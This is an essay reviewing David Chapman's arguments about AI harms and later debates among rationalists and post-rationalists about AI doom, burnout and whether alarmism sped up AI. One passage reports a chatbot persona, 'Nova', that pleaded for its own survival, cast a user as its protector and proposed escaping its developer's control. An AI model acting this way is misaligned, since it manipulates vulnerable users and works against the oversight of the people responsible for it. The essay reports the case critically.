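The first step in Chapman's argument was well established in 2023. Large social media companies ranked posts by predicted engagement, and they had a strong reason to because they sold advertising. It was much less clear whether the ranking made people more hostile or mainly exposed existing hostility.

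The case against ranking algorithms has since weakened. The blogger ncase (2025), in *signal boost autumn 2025*, describes a study of a simulated social network in which language models played the users, deciding what to share and whom to follow. The network became polarised even when no algorithm ranked the posts, which suggests that ordinary sharing and following can be enough to divide people. The researchers also tested various reforms, and polarisation fell when they used "bridging" algorithms, which favour posts that appeal to people on opposing sides.

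Language models are imperfect stand-ins for people. ncase mentions another study in which the models reproduced 1,000 real people's answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. That is quite accurate, but answering questions isn't the same as taking part in a crowd for years. If the earlier study's result carries over to real networks, switching recommenders off wouldn't cure polarisation, though changing what they reward might still reduce it. Chapman would then be partly right about the danger of rewarding engagement, but would have overstated how much of the trouble recommenders cause.

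Evidence that AI is changing how politicians campaign has grown since 2023. In *will ai break democracy or fix it*, New Public expects politicians to eagerly use tools that tailor content to each voter. A candidate for Georgia's state House of Representatives in 2024 was among the first to use AI to generate blog posts, images and podcasts about his policies. This shows that politicians are adopting the tools, but not that the tools have changed anyone's politics. The candidate also used AI on purpose, whereas Chapman's scenario is distinctive because nobody intends the result.

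New Public also reports that journalism was one of the first fields in which AI displaced workers, especially in sport, fashion and business reporting. This damages an institution, but the cause is cheap writing rather than a new ideology. Each problem could make the other worse. If the county in the example had lost its last local reporter, nobody would be there to check the accusation against the engineer.

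Chapman has the least evidence for the final step, from weakened institutions to collapse. Weak institutions have preceded dictatorships and wars, but many of these happened long before recommenders existed. In 2023 he wrote that scenarios in which AI degrades critical institutions to the point of collapse seemed "not just likely, but well under way". It is hard to tell whether the following three years support this claim, because he doesn't say how much decline would count as being under way.

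A MetaFilter commenter who knew something about ideologies and political institutions thought Chapman was wildly wrong about both. In the commenter's view, Chapman thinks too much like someone who is always online, treats people's behaviour as more determined than history suggests, and badly underestimates how well people adapt. The last point has some support. The YouGov survey on technology found that large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans were concerned about its effect on misinformation, and people who distrust what they see online may be harder to recruit. But they may also stop believing accurate reports, which would weaken institutions in another way.

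Other commenters in chavenet's thread questioned whether AI was the right thing to blame. One noted that Chapman includes corporate behaviour, web advertising and various social ills under "AI", and another wondered whether the root evil was simply capitalism. The objection barely weakens his argument about power, since he thinks a large unchecked pool of it is dangerous whoever uses it. But it does affect the remedy, because if a company would keep chasing engagement by other means after giving up AI, the way it makes money needs to change too.

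### Losing the ability to make sense of things

Chapman thinks AI might end the world, but he considers it more likely that AI will destroy our ability to make sense of the world, and with it our ability to act. He imagines governments taking radical actions that their own leaders can't explain, companies following strategies they don't understand, and once-respected sources publishing "mysteriously persuasive nonsense". People who could no longer understand the world would feel helpless and find it meaningless.

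The metarational side of the book shows here. In the earlier example of the damp beam, the engineer had to know what the formula assumed and what the building was like to judge whether the formula suited that particular beam. If an AI recommends a strategy and nobody can find out what the recommendation was based on, nobody can judge whether the strategy suits the situation. They can only accept or reject it. This is a loss even when the advice is good, because advice is hard to adapt to a changed situation if nobody knows the reasons for it.

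Optimising a recommender for engagement also resembles what Chapman criticises in rationalism, which is trusting a fixed criterion to give the right answer everywhere. Engagement is a rough sign that people like what they see, but it is also high when they are furious. A measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it, a failure that economists and AI researchers call Goodhart's law.

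The LessWrong reader who defended good scenarios doubted that powerful optimisers always spoil what we value, and cited an argument about air conditioners. Another writer on the site had claimed that shoppers kept buying an inferior type because they didn't realise a much better one existed, but commenters found that its advantages were smaller and less general than claimed. Because the claim had been hand-picked as an example of market failure, the reader took its weakness as evidence for the doubt. This is a fair point about air conditioners, whose buyers can feel whether the room is cool, but it is less reassuring about recommender systems, because much of the harm Chapman describes falls on people who never used the sites that run them.

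Another LessWrong reader accepted the warning about decisions that no one understands, but noted that most people already don't understand many of the decisions governments and organisations make. Most citizens, then, might find the change hard to notice. At present, though, an official or specialist can usually explain a decision and be questioned about it. Chapman worries about a time when the specialists don't understand it either. Large organisations already come close to this in places, so the difference is one of degree, but quite a big one.

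Chapman's concern with meaning goes back to his earlier writing, which treats making sense of life as a practical problem that people can get better or worse at. Other post-rationalists who found rationalism empty turned to ritual or meditation. Chapman's less mystical worry here is whether people can still understand their situation well enough to do anything about it.

Chapman fears that people who feel helpless may eventually revolt against the machines and destroy systems they depend on for survival. He also wants to shut AI down, so he needs a shutdown that goes better than the revolt would. Presumably it would have to come early, while engineers and officials still know which hospitals and power grids rely on which systems and can remove those systems carefully. But he also writes that we may have missed our chance to switch off the AI that can already wreck civilisation.

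## Chapman's proposals for a future without AI, and how they have held up

Chapman thinks it may be too late to switch off the AI that can wreck a civilisation, but much of what he recommends would help even if nobody managed to. *Practical Actions You Can Take Against AI Risks, and, End Digital Surveillance* (2023), an audio version of two of his chapters, has suggestions for the general public, computer professionals, AI ethics and safety organisations, funders and governments. Chapman, in *Fluidity*, the authorised audiobook of his work, goes through seven kinds of action:

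1. End digital surveillance. Programmers could build tools that block the collection of personal data and governments could ban it, which would deprive harmful AI of a main resource.
2. Make computer systems secure from the start. Computer professionals would have to build them and governments would have to require them. An AI, or anybody else, would then find it harder to gain power by breaking in.
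3. Mistrust machine learning. People who choose software can avoid it and governments can regulate it, so that fewer decisions depend on a technology Chapman considers unfixably unreliable.
4. Fight unsafe AI with science and engineering. If funders paid researchers to find out how current systems work, they could identify specific risks and develop safer technology.
5. Spurn artificial ideology. Ordinary readers can refuse to join the movements that recommender systems have accidentally created, which would leave those movements with fewer followers.
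6. Recognise that AI is probably doing more harm than good. The companies that run harmful systems, or governments if the companies refuse, should shut them down and not wait for someone to make them safe.
7. Give AI a bad public image. Campaigners and the public could embarrass the companies that pay for AI research until they lost interest in funding it.

Chapman's call to shut down harmful systems doesn't depend on an apocalypse, because he thinks current and near-future AI does net harm even if we ignore the longer-term risks. This is hard to assess because "AI" covers so many things. Someone could easily believe that recommender systems are harmful on balance and translation software is beneficial. Chapman himself exempts "narrow" AI, meaning systems specialised for particular technical tasks, which he thinks are probably useful and safe.

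### Limits on data collection

A recommender system compares one person's clicks with those of millions of other people. Without those records, a company would find it much harder to work out which accusation will enrage which reader. Chapman thinks that eliminating such databases would reduce several major risks, and that both technical and political approaches are feasible. Examples would be a browser that hides its user's history and a law against selling location data.

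These limits would have less effect on language models. *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that developers have scraped so much public English text that by some accounts they have run out of it. Most people wouldn't call it surveillance to collect old novels and encyclopaedias. But the brief also lists sources that are much closer to what Chapman had in mind. Large platforms train models on their users' personal data, some developers buy data from brokers, and others keep people's conversations with chatbots to improve later models.

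Those conversations are a form of surveillance that had barely begun when Chapman was writing. A search company may know that someone has looked up divorce lawyers, but a chatbot company may also know details of the marriage. A law that only stopped companies from tracking people across websites wouldn't cover these conversations. It would also come too late to affect models that developers had already trained, since deleting a database doesn't remove what a model learned from it. The law would affect recommenders more because they need current information about what people like.

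Even so, a ban might not prevent the kind of disaster Chapman describes. In the earlier water-treatment plant example, a company with no personal records could still count clicks, and the post accusing the engineer of poisoning children would still get more clicks than the engineer's explanation. Everyone in the county might then see the same inflammatory post instead of one chosen for each person. To stop that, the company would have to change what it rewards, for example by favouring posts that appeal to both sides.

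### Making AI costly and unpopular

Chapman's plan to spoil AI's reputation has had a fairly clear test, because by 2026 that reputation was bad and the Quinnipiac poll had found widespread worry. In August, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, agreeing that the public has a negative view of AI and calling this a big problem. Amodei blamed decades of distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry more than warnings about AI's risks. He didn't think a glitzy marketing campaign would help, since most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive.

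Companies kept developing AI anyway. According to Fluidity's *AI Is Net Harmful, and, A Negative Public Image For AI* (2024), most funding for AI research comes from the advertising industry, which may mainly want to look good to offset the obvious harm it does. This was a reasonable guess about companies such as Google and Meta, which make most of their money from advertising, but it fits Anthropic badly because Anthropic sells AI. Oil companies have shown that a company can tolerate a lot of embarrassment about a product if people still buy it.

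Bad publicity may still work through politics. Most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, and politicians who need votes have a reason to listen. That mechanism is much closer to Aella's plan to get people to call their representatives than to the one Chapman proposed.

Public mistrust, government regulation and a lasting bad reputation would make it riskier, both socially and legally, to use AI to produce text and pictures. Readers might cancel a newsletter on learning that a chatbot wrote it, and a court might hold a publisher responsible for a text generator's false accusation just as if an employee had written it. These risks would matter most to people who publish on an enormous scale. If a propagandist can generate posts for a hundredth of a penny each, an expected fine of one penny per post makes the operation about a hundred times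 as expensive. The same fine would be negligible for someone who uses AI to write one careful essay.

It is hard to find out whom to penalize. Borretti discovered that AI had written a book he reviewed, so authors evidently don't always disclose this. If the penalty depends on people admitting that they used AI, it will fall on honest people and miss propagandists. It would also do nothing about the inflammatory posts that people write themselves, which Chapman's account of social collapse begins with.

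### *Gradient Dissent*

*Gradient Dissent*, a technical companion to the book, defends Chapman's claim that machine learning is unreliable. The title is a pun on gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, which is a very large formula containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program measures how wrong the network's output is for an example, then works backwards through the formula to find how much each number contributed to the error (backpropagation, or "backprop"). It then changes each number slightly to reduce the error. After a huge number of repetitions the network may work very well, but nobody has chosen the numbers or knows what most of them do.

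Chapman calls the resulting systems extremely expensive, poorly understood, deceptive, unreliable, dependent on large amounts of data and inherently limited. His analysis of image classifiers, which label what is in a photograph, suggests one way a network can be deceptive without intending to lie. He argues that classifiers are powerful because they check for a vast number of simple, shallow patterns at once. He had suggested as early as February 2016 that they probably relied on colour and texture.

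A classifier that correctly labels 99 out of 100 photographs of leopards may have learned only what spotted fur looks like. It will then do well in every test that uses wildlife photographs, but label a sofa with a spotted cover as a leopard. The test score is accurate, but the classifier's owners will naturally and wrongly conclude from it that the classifier has learned what a leopard looks like.

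Chapman thinks the usual vocabulary encourages such mistakes. He uses the word "backpropaganda" for misleading ways of talking about "neural networks". He thinks they help excuse a field that builds systems by trial and error, with no theory to guide it. People may be readier to trust something called an artificial brain than a program that counts spots, even if both are the same program.

Chapman doesn't think networks have to remain mysterious, though. He wants researchers to find out what method a trained network uses to do its job. He complains that AI scientists have concentrated on what happens during training and treated the network as a black box. He considers the best of this work scientifically excellent, but thinks the hypotheses it tests are mostly irrelevant to users and to society. A study of training might show how the leopard classifier's accuracy improves with more photographs.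 The kind of study Chapman prefers would show that the classifier relies on spots, so its owners would know that it could mistake a spotted sofa for a leopard.

Engineers could use that knowledge to limit the damage. They often make safe things out of parts that sometimes fail; an airliner, for example, can be designed to fly on one engine. Similarly, they could restrict a network to the kind of photographs it handles well, or check its answers by an unrelated method. Chapman thinks enforcing engineering norms could make AI considerably safer. But he believes the defects are inherent in the technology, so he sees this as a way to reduce harm until people can replace neural networks with something better.

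It is harder to say what should replace them. Chapman says that quite different methods could plausibly make text generators more reliable, cheaper and more capable, then asks whether this would be good or bad. By his own argument, it might well be bad. Someone who fears power more than intelligence has little reason to want a cheaper, more capable text generator, and a reliable propaganda machine may be even more dangerous than an unreliable one. The LessWrong writer had a similar worry about Softmax.

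### Shallow patterns and long arguments

A reader of *Gradient Dissent* might well have expected neural networks to stay bad at multi-step reasoning, because a system that is good at checking many shallow patterns at once should struggle with an argument in which the tenth step depends on the ninth. The chatbots of 2023 did often lose track of such arguments. Even a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will get through a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

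Reasoning models, which AI companies began to release in 2024, overcame much of this difficulty. They are still neural networks trained with backprop, but developers also use reinforcement learning to get them to write out intermediate steps before answering. The network takes in its own earlier steps, so a calculation too long for a single pass can continue for thousands of steps, and the model has a chance to catch a mistake and go back. Chapman may still be right about what a network does in a single pass, but it no longer follows that networks can't do long chains of reasoning.

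The strongest evidence comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of open problems, and people have been trying AI on them. Early in 2026 an AI system solved number 728 more or less by itself after some feedback, and the mathematician Terence Tao said that, as far as anyone knew, the result wasn't in the existing literature. Later GPT-5.4 Pro, a model from OpenAI, solved number 1196. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years on a related conjecture, said the proof was from "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of the most beautiful proofs. Then in November a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to settle since 1859.

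None of this required AI to become as reliable as a bridge. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only one attempt out of a hundred. If the attempts are independent, 300 of them give about a 95% chance of at least one success. As long as a mathematician or a proof-checking program can identify the correct proof, the failures waste only computing time. But a hospital can't give a patient 300 different doses and keep the best result. Chapman's complaint about reliability is therefore still strong where mistakes do serious harm or are hard to spot, but it was a poor guide to what AI would achieve in mathematics.

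### Whether AI speeds up science

People who want more powerful AI often say that it will cure diseases, which is the most altruistic reason for taking the risk. Chapman suggests that AI may be unnecessary for this, or even irrelevant. He thinks people who expect AI to transform science are relying, often without realising it, on a possibly mistaken idea of what intelligence contributes to research. He would rather look at what unusually intelligent people actually do, and at what exceptional scientists do differently from mediocre ones.

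Chapman's main objection is that progress requires experiments, and he thinks the proposals for speeding it up by having AI automate them are mistaken. Some experiments are slow for reasons unrelated to intelligence. For example, a study of whether a drug makes mice live longer has to run for about as long as mice live.

Chapman thinks we already know how to speed up science dramatically, which is to stop obstructing it. For example, if a laboratory has to wait nine months for permission to test one promising drug, an AI that proposes ten more will only lengthen the queue, whereas faster approval would help at once. He also asks whether mediocre scientists could learn what the exceptional ones do. And he thinks great breakthroughs depend on rare social arrangements, which he calls "scenius", the musician Brian Eno's word for the genius of a whole scene rather than one person.

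Others have gone further and argued that AI might slow science. *How AI could slow scientific progress*, which comes from outside the post-rationalist scene, describes the common view among technologists that AI will help at every stage of research, from summarising earlier work to peer review. It warns that many early common-sense predictions about how a new technology would affect an institution were wrong. Speeding up each stage doesn't always speed up the whole process. If every scientist writes three times as many papers and nobody has time to read them properly, an important result may take longer to get noticed.

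The mathematical results of 2026 refute the broadest version of Chapman's claim, at least if mathematics counts as a science. They weaken his argument about experiments much less, since pure mathematics hardly needs any. A computer can quickly check a suitably written proof, but learning whether a drug works may take years. In an extreme case, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis immediately established all the published theorems that had assumed it was true, of which there were many. Biology has no equivalent, since even with a correct theory of ageing, people would still have to make a treatment and test it.

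These results show that mathematics is accelerating, and give some reason to expect the same in other fields where a computer can check the answer, such as algorithm design. They aren't good evidence that medicine will speed up as much. Still, Chapman would have to admit that intelligence can be the main bottleneck in at least one important subject, and that machines can supply it.

Chapman would also have to explain why the help came from GPT-5.4 Pro, a general-purpose language model. He recommended narrow systems for technical work and wanted people to abandon this sort of technology. If the world had taken his advice in 2023, it might have been safer, but it probably wouldn't have had that proof of problem 1196 by now.

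Chapman's ideas about the social side of science have held up better. Before AI could solve problem 728, the community around a website devoted to Erdős's problems had to reconstruct what the problem was meant to be. When an AI solution to problem 897 appeared, the literature already contained an essentially identical one. Proof-checking software doesn't test whether a result is new, so somebody has to know the literature. The website, where professionals and enthusiasts share a list of problems and correct one another in public, seems much like the scenius Chapman admires, and it made AI more useful.

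That doesn't show that reforming institutions would do more for science than AI would, because nobody has tried the two separately and compared them. *How AI could slow scientific progress* mentions cuts to federal science funding in the United States, but Chapman doesn't mean cutting scientists' funding when he talks about getting out of their way.

### Whether Chapman has changed his mind

Chapman promised to change sides if somebody found a believable path to a good future with AI. The mathematical proofs are a benefit of AI, but they don't meet this condition because they don't show how to keep such benefits while avoiding social collapse or a dangerous concentration of power. They do suggest that we would lose more from a shutdown than he claimed.

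His more recent work doesn't settle the question. In late 2025 Chapman mostly discussed Vajrayana Buddhism on the *Meaningness Podcast*, and he also recorded a long conversation with Jake Orthwein about the psychologist Jordan Peterson. He and his spouse, Charlie Awbery, were planning a project for 2026 on subjects such as personal development and socially useful business. AI comes up in the Peterson conversation mainly as history. Chapman recalls how he and Phil Agre criticized 1980s planning research, which treated intelligent action as making a plan and then carrying it out.

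Chapman also had trouble with the AI tools used on the podcast. He used AI to cut the pauses from his video with Orthwein, which made the picture jerky, and to make the two men seem to look at the camera, which made them uncanny. He couldn't undo either change. He tells people not to read the AI-generated transcript because it is "actively misleading in places". He evidently still mistrusts machine learning but is willing to use it for small jobs, which is broadly consistent with the book. These complaints don't show whether he still expects AI to wreck civilisation.

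The case described here rests on Chapman alone, so it would be a mistake to treat his conclusions as the metarational view of AI. Other people can accept everything he says about the limits of formal methods and still disagree about what to do. The engineer with the damp beam keeps using formulas but learns when to trust them, and someone might reasonably treat neural networks the same way.

Chapman's temperament is also evident in a short video he made in late 2025 about *kadag*, a term from Dzogchen, the branch of Buddhism that has influenced him most. He explains it as the recognition that nothing is fundamentally wrong with the world, which means there are no cosmic problems, only practical ones. He adds that there are still many things we don't like and should change. He wasn't talking about AI, but he took a similarly practical approach to it when he wrote that AI might end the world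 and then recommended better cybersecurity.

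## Burnout and calls to step back from AI doom

People who stop talking about AI doom often don't say why, so they can all seem to have doom fatigue. Some are exhausted, and others have decided that raising the alarm made things worse, but both groups still think AI is dangerous. A few now consider a catastrophe less likely than they once did.

Being tired or afraid of a danger is not evidence about it. Someone who lives below a cracked dam may get so sick of worrying that they stop reading the engineers' reports, but the dam is still just as likely to burst. People can also be terrified of a dam that is sound.

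### Tyler Alterman's illness

Tyler Alterman is the clearest case of exhaustion in the scene. Burton, writing in The New Atlantis, places him "somewhere in the postrationalist landscape". At the Centre for Effective Altruism, Alterman thought his "vitamin deficiency" was a sacrifice that anyone has to make to think clearly and save lives. He then became severely depressed, and a stress-related gastrointestinal illness made the depression worse. He was too ill to work for a few years, and it took him that long to realise that the kinds of creativity he had dismissed as irrational or useless were essential to his functioning.

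Alterman also came to want friends he liked and understood, instead of people he had screened for their usefulness as allies in reducing existential risk. Someone who thinks everyone's survival may depend on their work can easily see an evening with a friend who can't help as a waste. But Alterman then lost several years of work to illness, so living this way can also set back the work itself.

He concluded that rationalists had neglected intuition, which he called "an incredibly powerful epistemic tool", and that it could help them find the truth and save the world. Burton doesn't report that he stopped believing the danger was real. In September 2020 he announced the "dawn of the metatribe" in a Twitter thread that several of Burton's interviewees knew about. He used "metatribe" to mean a broad set of people who are spiritual without being traditionally religious, and who have political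 opinions without belonging to the left, right or centre. He later compiled the *Orange TPOT* directory, so he seems to have put much of his recovered energy into building another community.

When Alterman later wrote about AI, he wrote about chatbots. *Cognitive security is now as important as basic literacy* describes a relative he calls Bob, who is over 60 and has a background in robotics. Bob had been talking to ChatGPT for a week, and it had taken on the persona of "Nova", a self-aware AI that would cease to exist without his attention. It called Bob its protector, asked him to put it in touch with Alterman, and proposed finding it a home outside OpenAI's control.

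Alterman joined a call and told the model to drop the role-play. It switched to a neutral voice and explained that it had produced Nova to suit what Bob seemed to want. Bob got upset that Alterman might be destroying Nova, and the model went back to speaking as Nova and defended the persona. Bob changed his mind when he heard Alterman make the model switch personalities at will, including to a dim one called Robert.

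Alterman is the only source for this, and one reader thought it sounded embellished. But the AI researcher Joscha Bach, quoted in *Going Nova*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, said that three people had come to him with the same experience. Bach interpreted it differently, because he considered ChatGPT's neutral persona less authentic than Nova.

Alterman calls such chats "AI parasites" and fears that they will live off people's money, attention and talent. He recommends teaching people to feel disgust at them, as they do at rats, and distrusting anyone online whom you haven't met in person or on a video call. He thanks several people for spreading this sort of knowledge, including Emmett Shear, Grimes and, "on some days", roon. He still uses the technology many times a day.

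Alterman's account is about harm from a current system that, in his view, had no self to preserve, not about extinction. This is closer to Chapman's worries than to Yudkowsky's. Nova's output did include pleas for its own survival, as the extinction argument would lead one to expect of a system with goals, but Alterman treats them as role-play that Bob prompted unintentionally. Alterman gives no p(doom) here, and his change of subject doesn't imply that his is low.

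### A date for reconsidering

Alterman stopped because he was too ill to go on. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) suggested that rationalists agree in advance on a time to reconsider. He joined the community in 2011 and writes about CFAR's early workshops as an insider. He doesn't discuss post-rationalism in the post, but he shares the post-rationalists' complaint that rationalists pay too little attention to their emotions.

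In mid-2025, he thought that if 2028 arrived and "the situation feels basically like it does today", rationalists should pause and ask themselves whether to keep focusing on doom. He admitted that he couldn't define "basically like it does today" precisely and asked readers to suggest details. He wasn't telling anyone to stop focusing on doom yet, and he had preordered *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book about extinction by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

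Valentine compares the proposal to a stop loss order. An investor tells a broker beforehand to sell a share if it falls to, say, £80, because once it has fallen there will always seem to be a reason to hold on a little longer. Valentine expects something similar with AI, and guesses that in 2028 people will admit that timelines were a bit longer than they had thought, then add that AGI really is just around the corner now. A friend of his likened this to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise in pitch for ever.

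By his account, rationalists have spent about two decades frightening people into giving money, frightening others or working on alignment. He argues that fear makes sense in a burning house, but that people in a house sinking into quicksand over decades, with no quick way out, would die anyway and be exhausted and scared until then. He also blames long-term fear for some bad behaviour, such as deceit about what projects were for and a habit of calling outsiders "NPCs", after the background characters in video games.

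He misses the hopes of 2011, when rationalists talked about making humanity saner and settling space. Now he hears people say there is no point in saving for retirement, as Aella says of herself, or ask whether it is ethical to have children. He points out that a toddler holding a toxic marker pen gets upset if you just take it away, but may be content if you offer a colourful whisk instead. He thinks adults would also do better if they had a future to aim for, and not only one to avoid.

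The most contentious part of the post is about trauma. Valentine imagines that many very clever people were hurt as infants, before they had words or a sense of time. Because they have no story to explain the pain, it affects how they see everything, and a danger such as AI gives them a way to express it. When other people agree that the situation is terrifying, they feel heard but not comforted, so they describe it in even darker terms. Valentine says he isn't sure this is happening, but he finds something like it plausible. He also accepts that the danger may be real.

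Valentine's 2028 proposal relies on the idea that fear of AI can distract people from an older pain, which he offered as a possibility they could check. He had put the idea much more strongly in an earlier post, where he compared fear of AI to alcoholism and urged readers to get sober. Several readers replied that they didn't feel this way and still thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity.

### Explaining a belief by its motives

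One commenter found the trauma theory too much like "Bulverism", C. S. Lewis's name for assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining why they made the mistake. For example, a tenant might say her landlord is overcharging her, and a friend might reply that she has resented authority since childhood. The friend may be right about that, but would still have to check the lease to find out whether she is being overcharged.

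Another commenter added that people outside LessWrong also argue that AI could kill everyone, and that the trauma of some rationalists doesn't make those arguments wrong. The theory also implies that traumatised people can't judge their own arguments, which the commenter thought came close to gaslighting (manipulating people into doubting their own perceptions).

Valentine replied that he was pretty sure he didn't mean "Bulverism". He hoped people could name reasonably clear signs that would show whether he was roughly right or wrong, then check for them later. He also defended pointing out when a reaction that supposedly contradicts the trauma theory is consistent with it, saying this would make the theory easier to test properly.

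This is a reasonable defence of what he was trying to do. Whether fear makes people choose bad strategies is an ordinary psychological question, and it matters even if the danger is real. But the defence depends on having signs that distress is driving the talk of doom, and Valentine mostly asked other people to supply them. When readers told him what would change their minds about AI, he said they were answering a different question. He did propose one sign, that forecasts of AGI keep turning out to be too early, but he thought it would be slow and noisy. It would also be hard to interpret, since people can be overconfident about a technology without having been distressed as infants.

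### Whether 2028 is a good test

Readers also criticised the date. One wrote that most people they knew with reasonably short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would be no surprise. Another suggested 2032 or 2034, because growth in companies' computing power for AI would probably have slowed by then. A third thought people should relax more now and sprint as the end gets near, which is the opposite of working flat out today and relaxing in 2028.

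Valentine had *AI 2027* in mind, a detailed April 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. He wondered whether its authors believed in such a short timeline or wanted to frighten people. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, answered that he had believed it. His median estimate was now the end of 2028, about a year later than he would have said a year before. He also pointed to a footnote on the scenario's front page, which gave the authors' median dates as somewhat later than 2027.

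As of December 2026, it is too early to apply Valentine's test, but the situation already feels very different from mid-2025. Rogue AI agents have alarmed the public, and the US government has forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model. According to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, Amazon researchers got Fable to disclose flaws in some software, and officials responded in June 2026 by imposing export controls on it. When Dario Amodei reportedly said this meant Anthropic couldn't have the model out, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, replied, "That's the point." If 2028 feels more like this than like mid-2025, the condition as Valentine worded it won't be met, so nobody will have to reconsider their views under the test.

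Valentine might not accept that, because he explained in the comments that he had never expected things to look fine, only more and more dire. Elsewhere in the post he says it will be time to turn to emotional work if by 2028 there is more evidence of "increasing direness than of actual manifest doom". That condition is much easier to meet than things looking fine. Valentine hasn't named a threshold for his stop loss that would separate real danger from fear caused by trauma. If AI really is becoming more dangerous, the signs will keep getting worse until a catastrophe happens, and before then people would see much the same thing as if the fear came from trauma.

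One reader also pointed out that a quiet 2028 would be better evidence about when superintelligence will arrive than about what it will do. The reader said a better reason for optimism would be a slowdown in algorithmic progress even as companies used increasingly capable coding software. There was no sign of such a slowdown by December 2026.

Valentine's claims about burnout don't depend on the date, but they don't fit everyone. One reader reported working 50 to 70 hours a week, in a "not especially dour" mood, on projects meant to help save the world, and expected to work about as hard if AGI were 15 years further off. Another replied that they used to say that sort of thing before they burned out.

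### The charge that the alarm backfired

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that the campaign against AI doom has failed, and that the people who warned about superintelligence helped create the companies now trying to build it. His reasons for thinking it failed have little to do with burnout. He has known leading rationalists since at least 2013, but that doesn't make him a post-rationalist.

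To make somebody afraid of superintelligence, you first have to convince them that it is possible and would be immensely powerful. Some ambitious people who hear this will want to build it. Landau-Taylor uses a fair amount of history to show that this happened. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference whose organisers wanted to popularise Yudkowsky's views, and within months they co-founded OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Anthropic's founders cited rationalist ideas about alignment when they left OpenAI to start a rival. For years effective altruist leaders also encouraged talented young researchers to work at these companies.

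Landau-Taylor says that people foresaw this. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, including the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, why they expected their awareness campaign to help when it might inspire people to speed up AI research. Both already knew the objection and agreed that the campaign could plausibly make things worse. He recalls that neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm or seemed especially interested in the question.

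Valentine has a similar suspicion about his own side. He thinks CFAR's main contribution was arguably helping to inspire Musk to create OpenAI, whereas Landau-Taylor emphasises the conference. Both may be right, but it is hard to trace Musk's decision to a particular workshop or meeting.

Landau-Taylor expected the campaigners to repeat the mistake with politicians. He thought that if they convinced the US government that AI was the key to the future, it would fund and organise AI research for military purposes, as it had with earlier technologies, rather than regulate the research to a halt. The events that Transformer describes only partly match this prediction. Besides restricting Fable, officials were reportedly working with Anthropic on common benchmarks for judging the severity of safeguard failures, which is a kind of regulation. But government lawyers were also defending Musk's company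 xAI as vital to national security, and said that its Grok model supported classified military operations and had been involved in strikes on Iran.

He also thinks that slowing AI down could backfire, because American institutions are getting less competent and a delay of five or ten years might leave an even worse government in charge when AGI arrives. He would rather campaigners worked on improving institutions in general. LessWrong readers replied that most people who want to buy time would use it for technical alignment research, which builds up whether or not governments improve. Some doubted that even a century of this research would be enough. On the Effective Altruism Forum, in a thread also called *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a commenter agreed that Yudkowsky's plans were very unlikely to happen soon, but argued that dangerous AI would probably do smaller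 amounts of damage first, and that slower development would give people more time to learn from it. For that to work, governments would have to be able to react to a disaster, which is easier than foreseeing one.

The backfire argument holds that campaigners against AI risk sped up AI development. Speeding it up did little damage if AI is harmless, and did the most if the campaigners were right about the danger. The argument is therefore a reason for more concern about AI, though people sometimes take it as a reason to relax.

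### Richard Ngo and the "one ring"

Richard Ngo made a related criticism on X in June 2026, during the dispute over Fable. The Manifold podcast episode *Dreamers and Doomers* introduces him as an independent AI researcher and philosopher who used to work on OpenAI's governance team. In the post, which Transformer quotes, Ngo wrote that the AI safety community had built a "memeplex" (a set of ideas that spread together) in which nobody could count as a serious and good person without "taking AGI seriously". He argued that people inside it come to feel that the whole future depends on the "one ring" of controlling AI that can improve itself.

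The ring comes from Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, where it gives its owner great power and corrupts even those who mean to do good with it. Ngo thinks the ideas spread because people feel virtuous when they persuade others to take AGI seriously. Then, he says, the memeplex "shuts off their imagination". The belief that whoever controls self-improving AI will control the future might start a race. People who hold it will want good people to get there first, and they probably think that they and their friends are good people, as their rivals do about themselves.

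In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) makes the historical case at greater length. He argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI over the past decade, and that an approach he calls "pragmatic alignment" helped the three leading AGI companies push ahead in the name of safety. As a result, the distinction between research that makes AI safer and research that makes it more capable lost most of its meaning. For example, a chatbot that follows instructions better is in some ways safer, but it is also a better product, and the profits pay for a more powerful one.

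Describing ideas as "infecting" people is open to the same objection as Valentine's trauma theory, since an idea can be true even if it spreads because it flatters the people who repeat it. But Ngo mainly criticizes what people did with the belief that AGI is dangerous, and his criticism doesn't depend on that belief being false.

### Whether companies would have raced anyway

The obvious reply to Landau-Taylor and Ngo is that somebody would have built powerful AI anyway. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a LessWrong response to Ngo, gives some examples. Yann LeCun, who co-founded Meta's AI laboratory, was still unconvinced by the alignment community in 2024, and that July Meta had a model only one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on an index of capabilities. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close enough to attract wide attention in January 2025, and xAI's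 Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 in July 2025. Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had agreed to hold back, others were close enough to overtake them.

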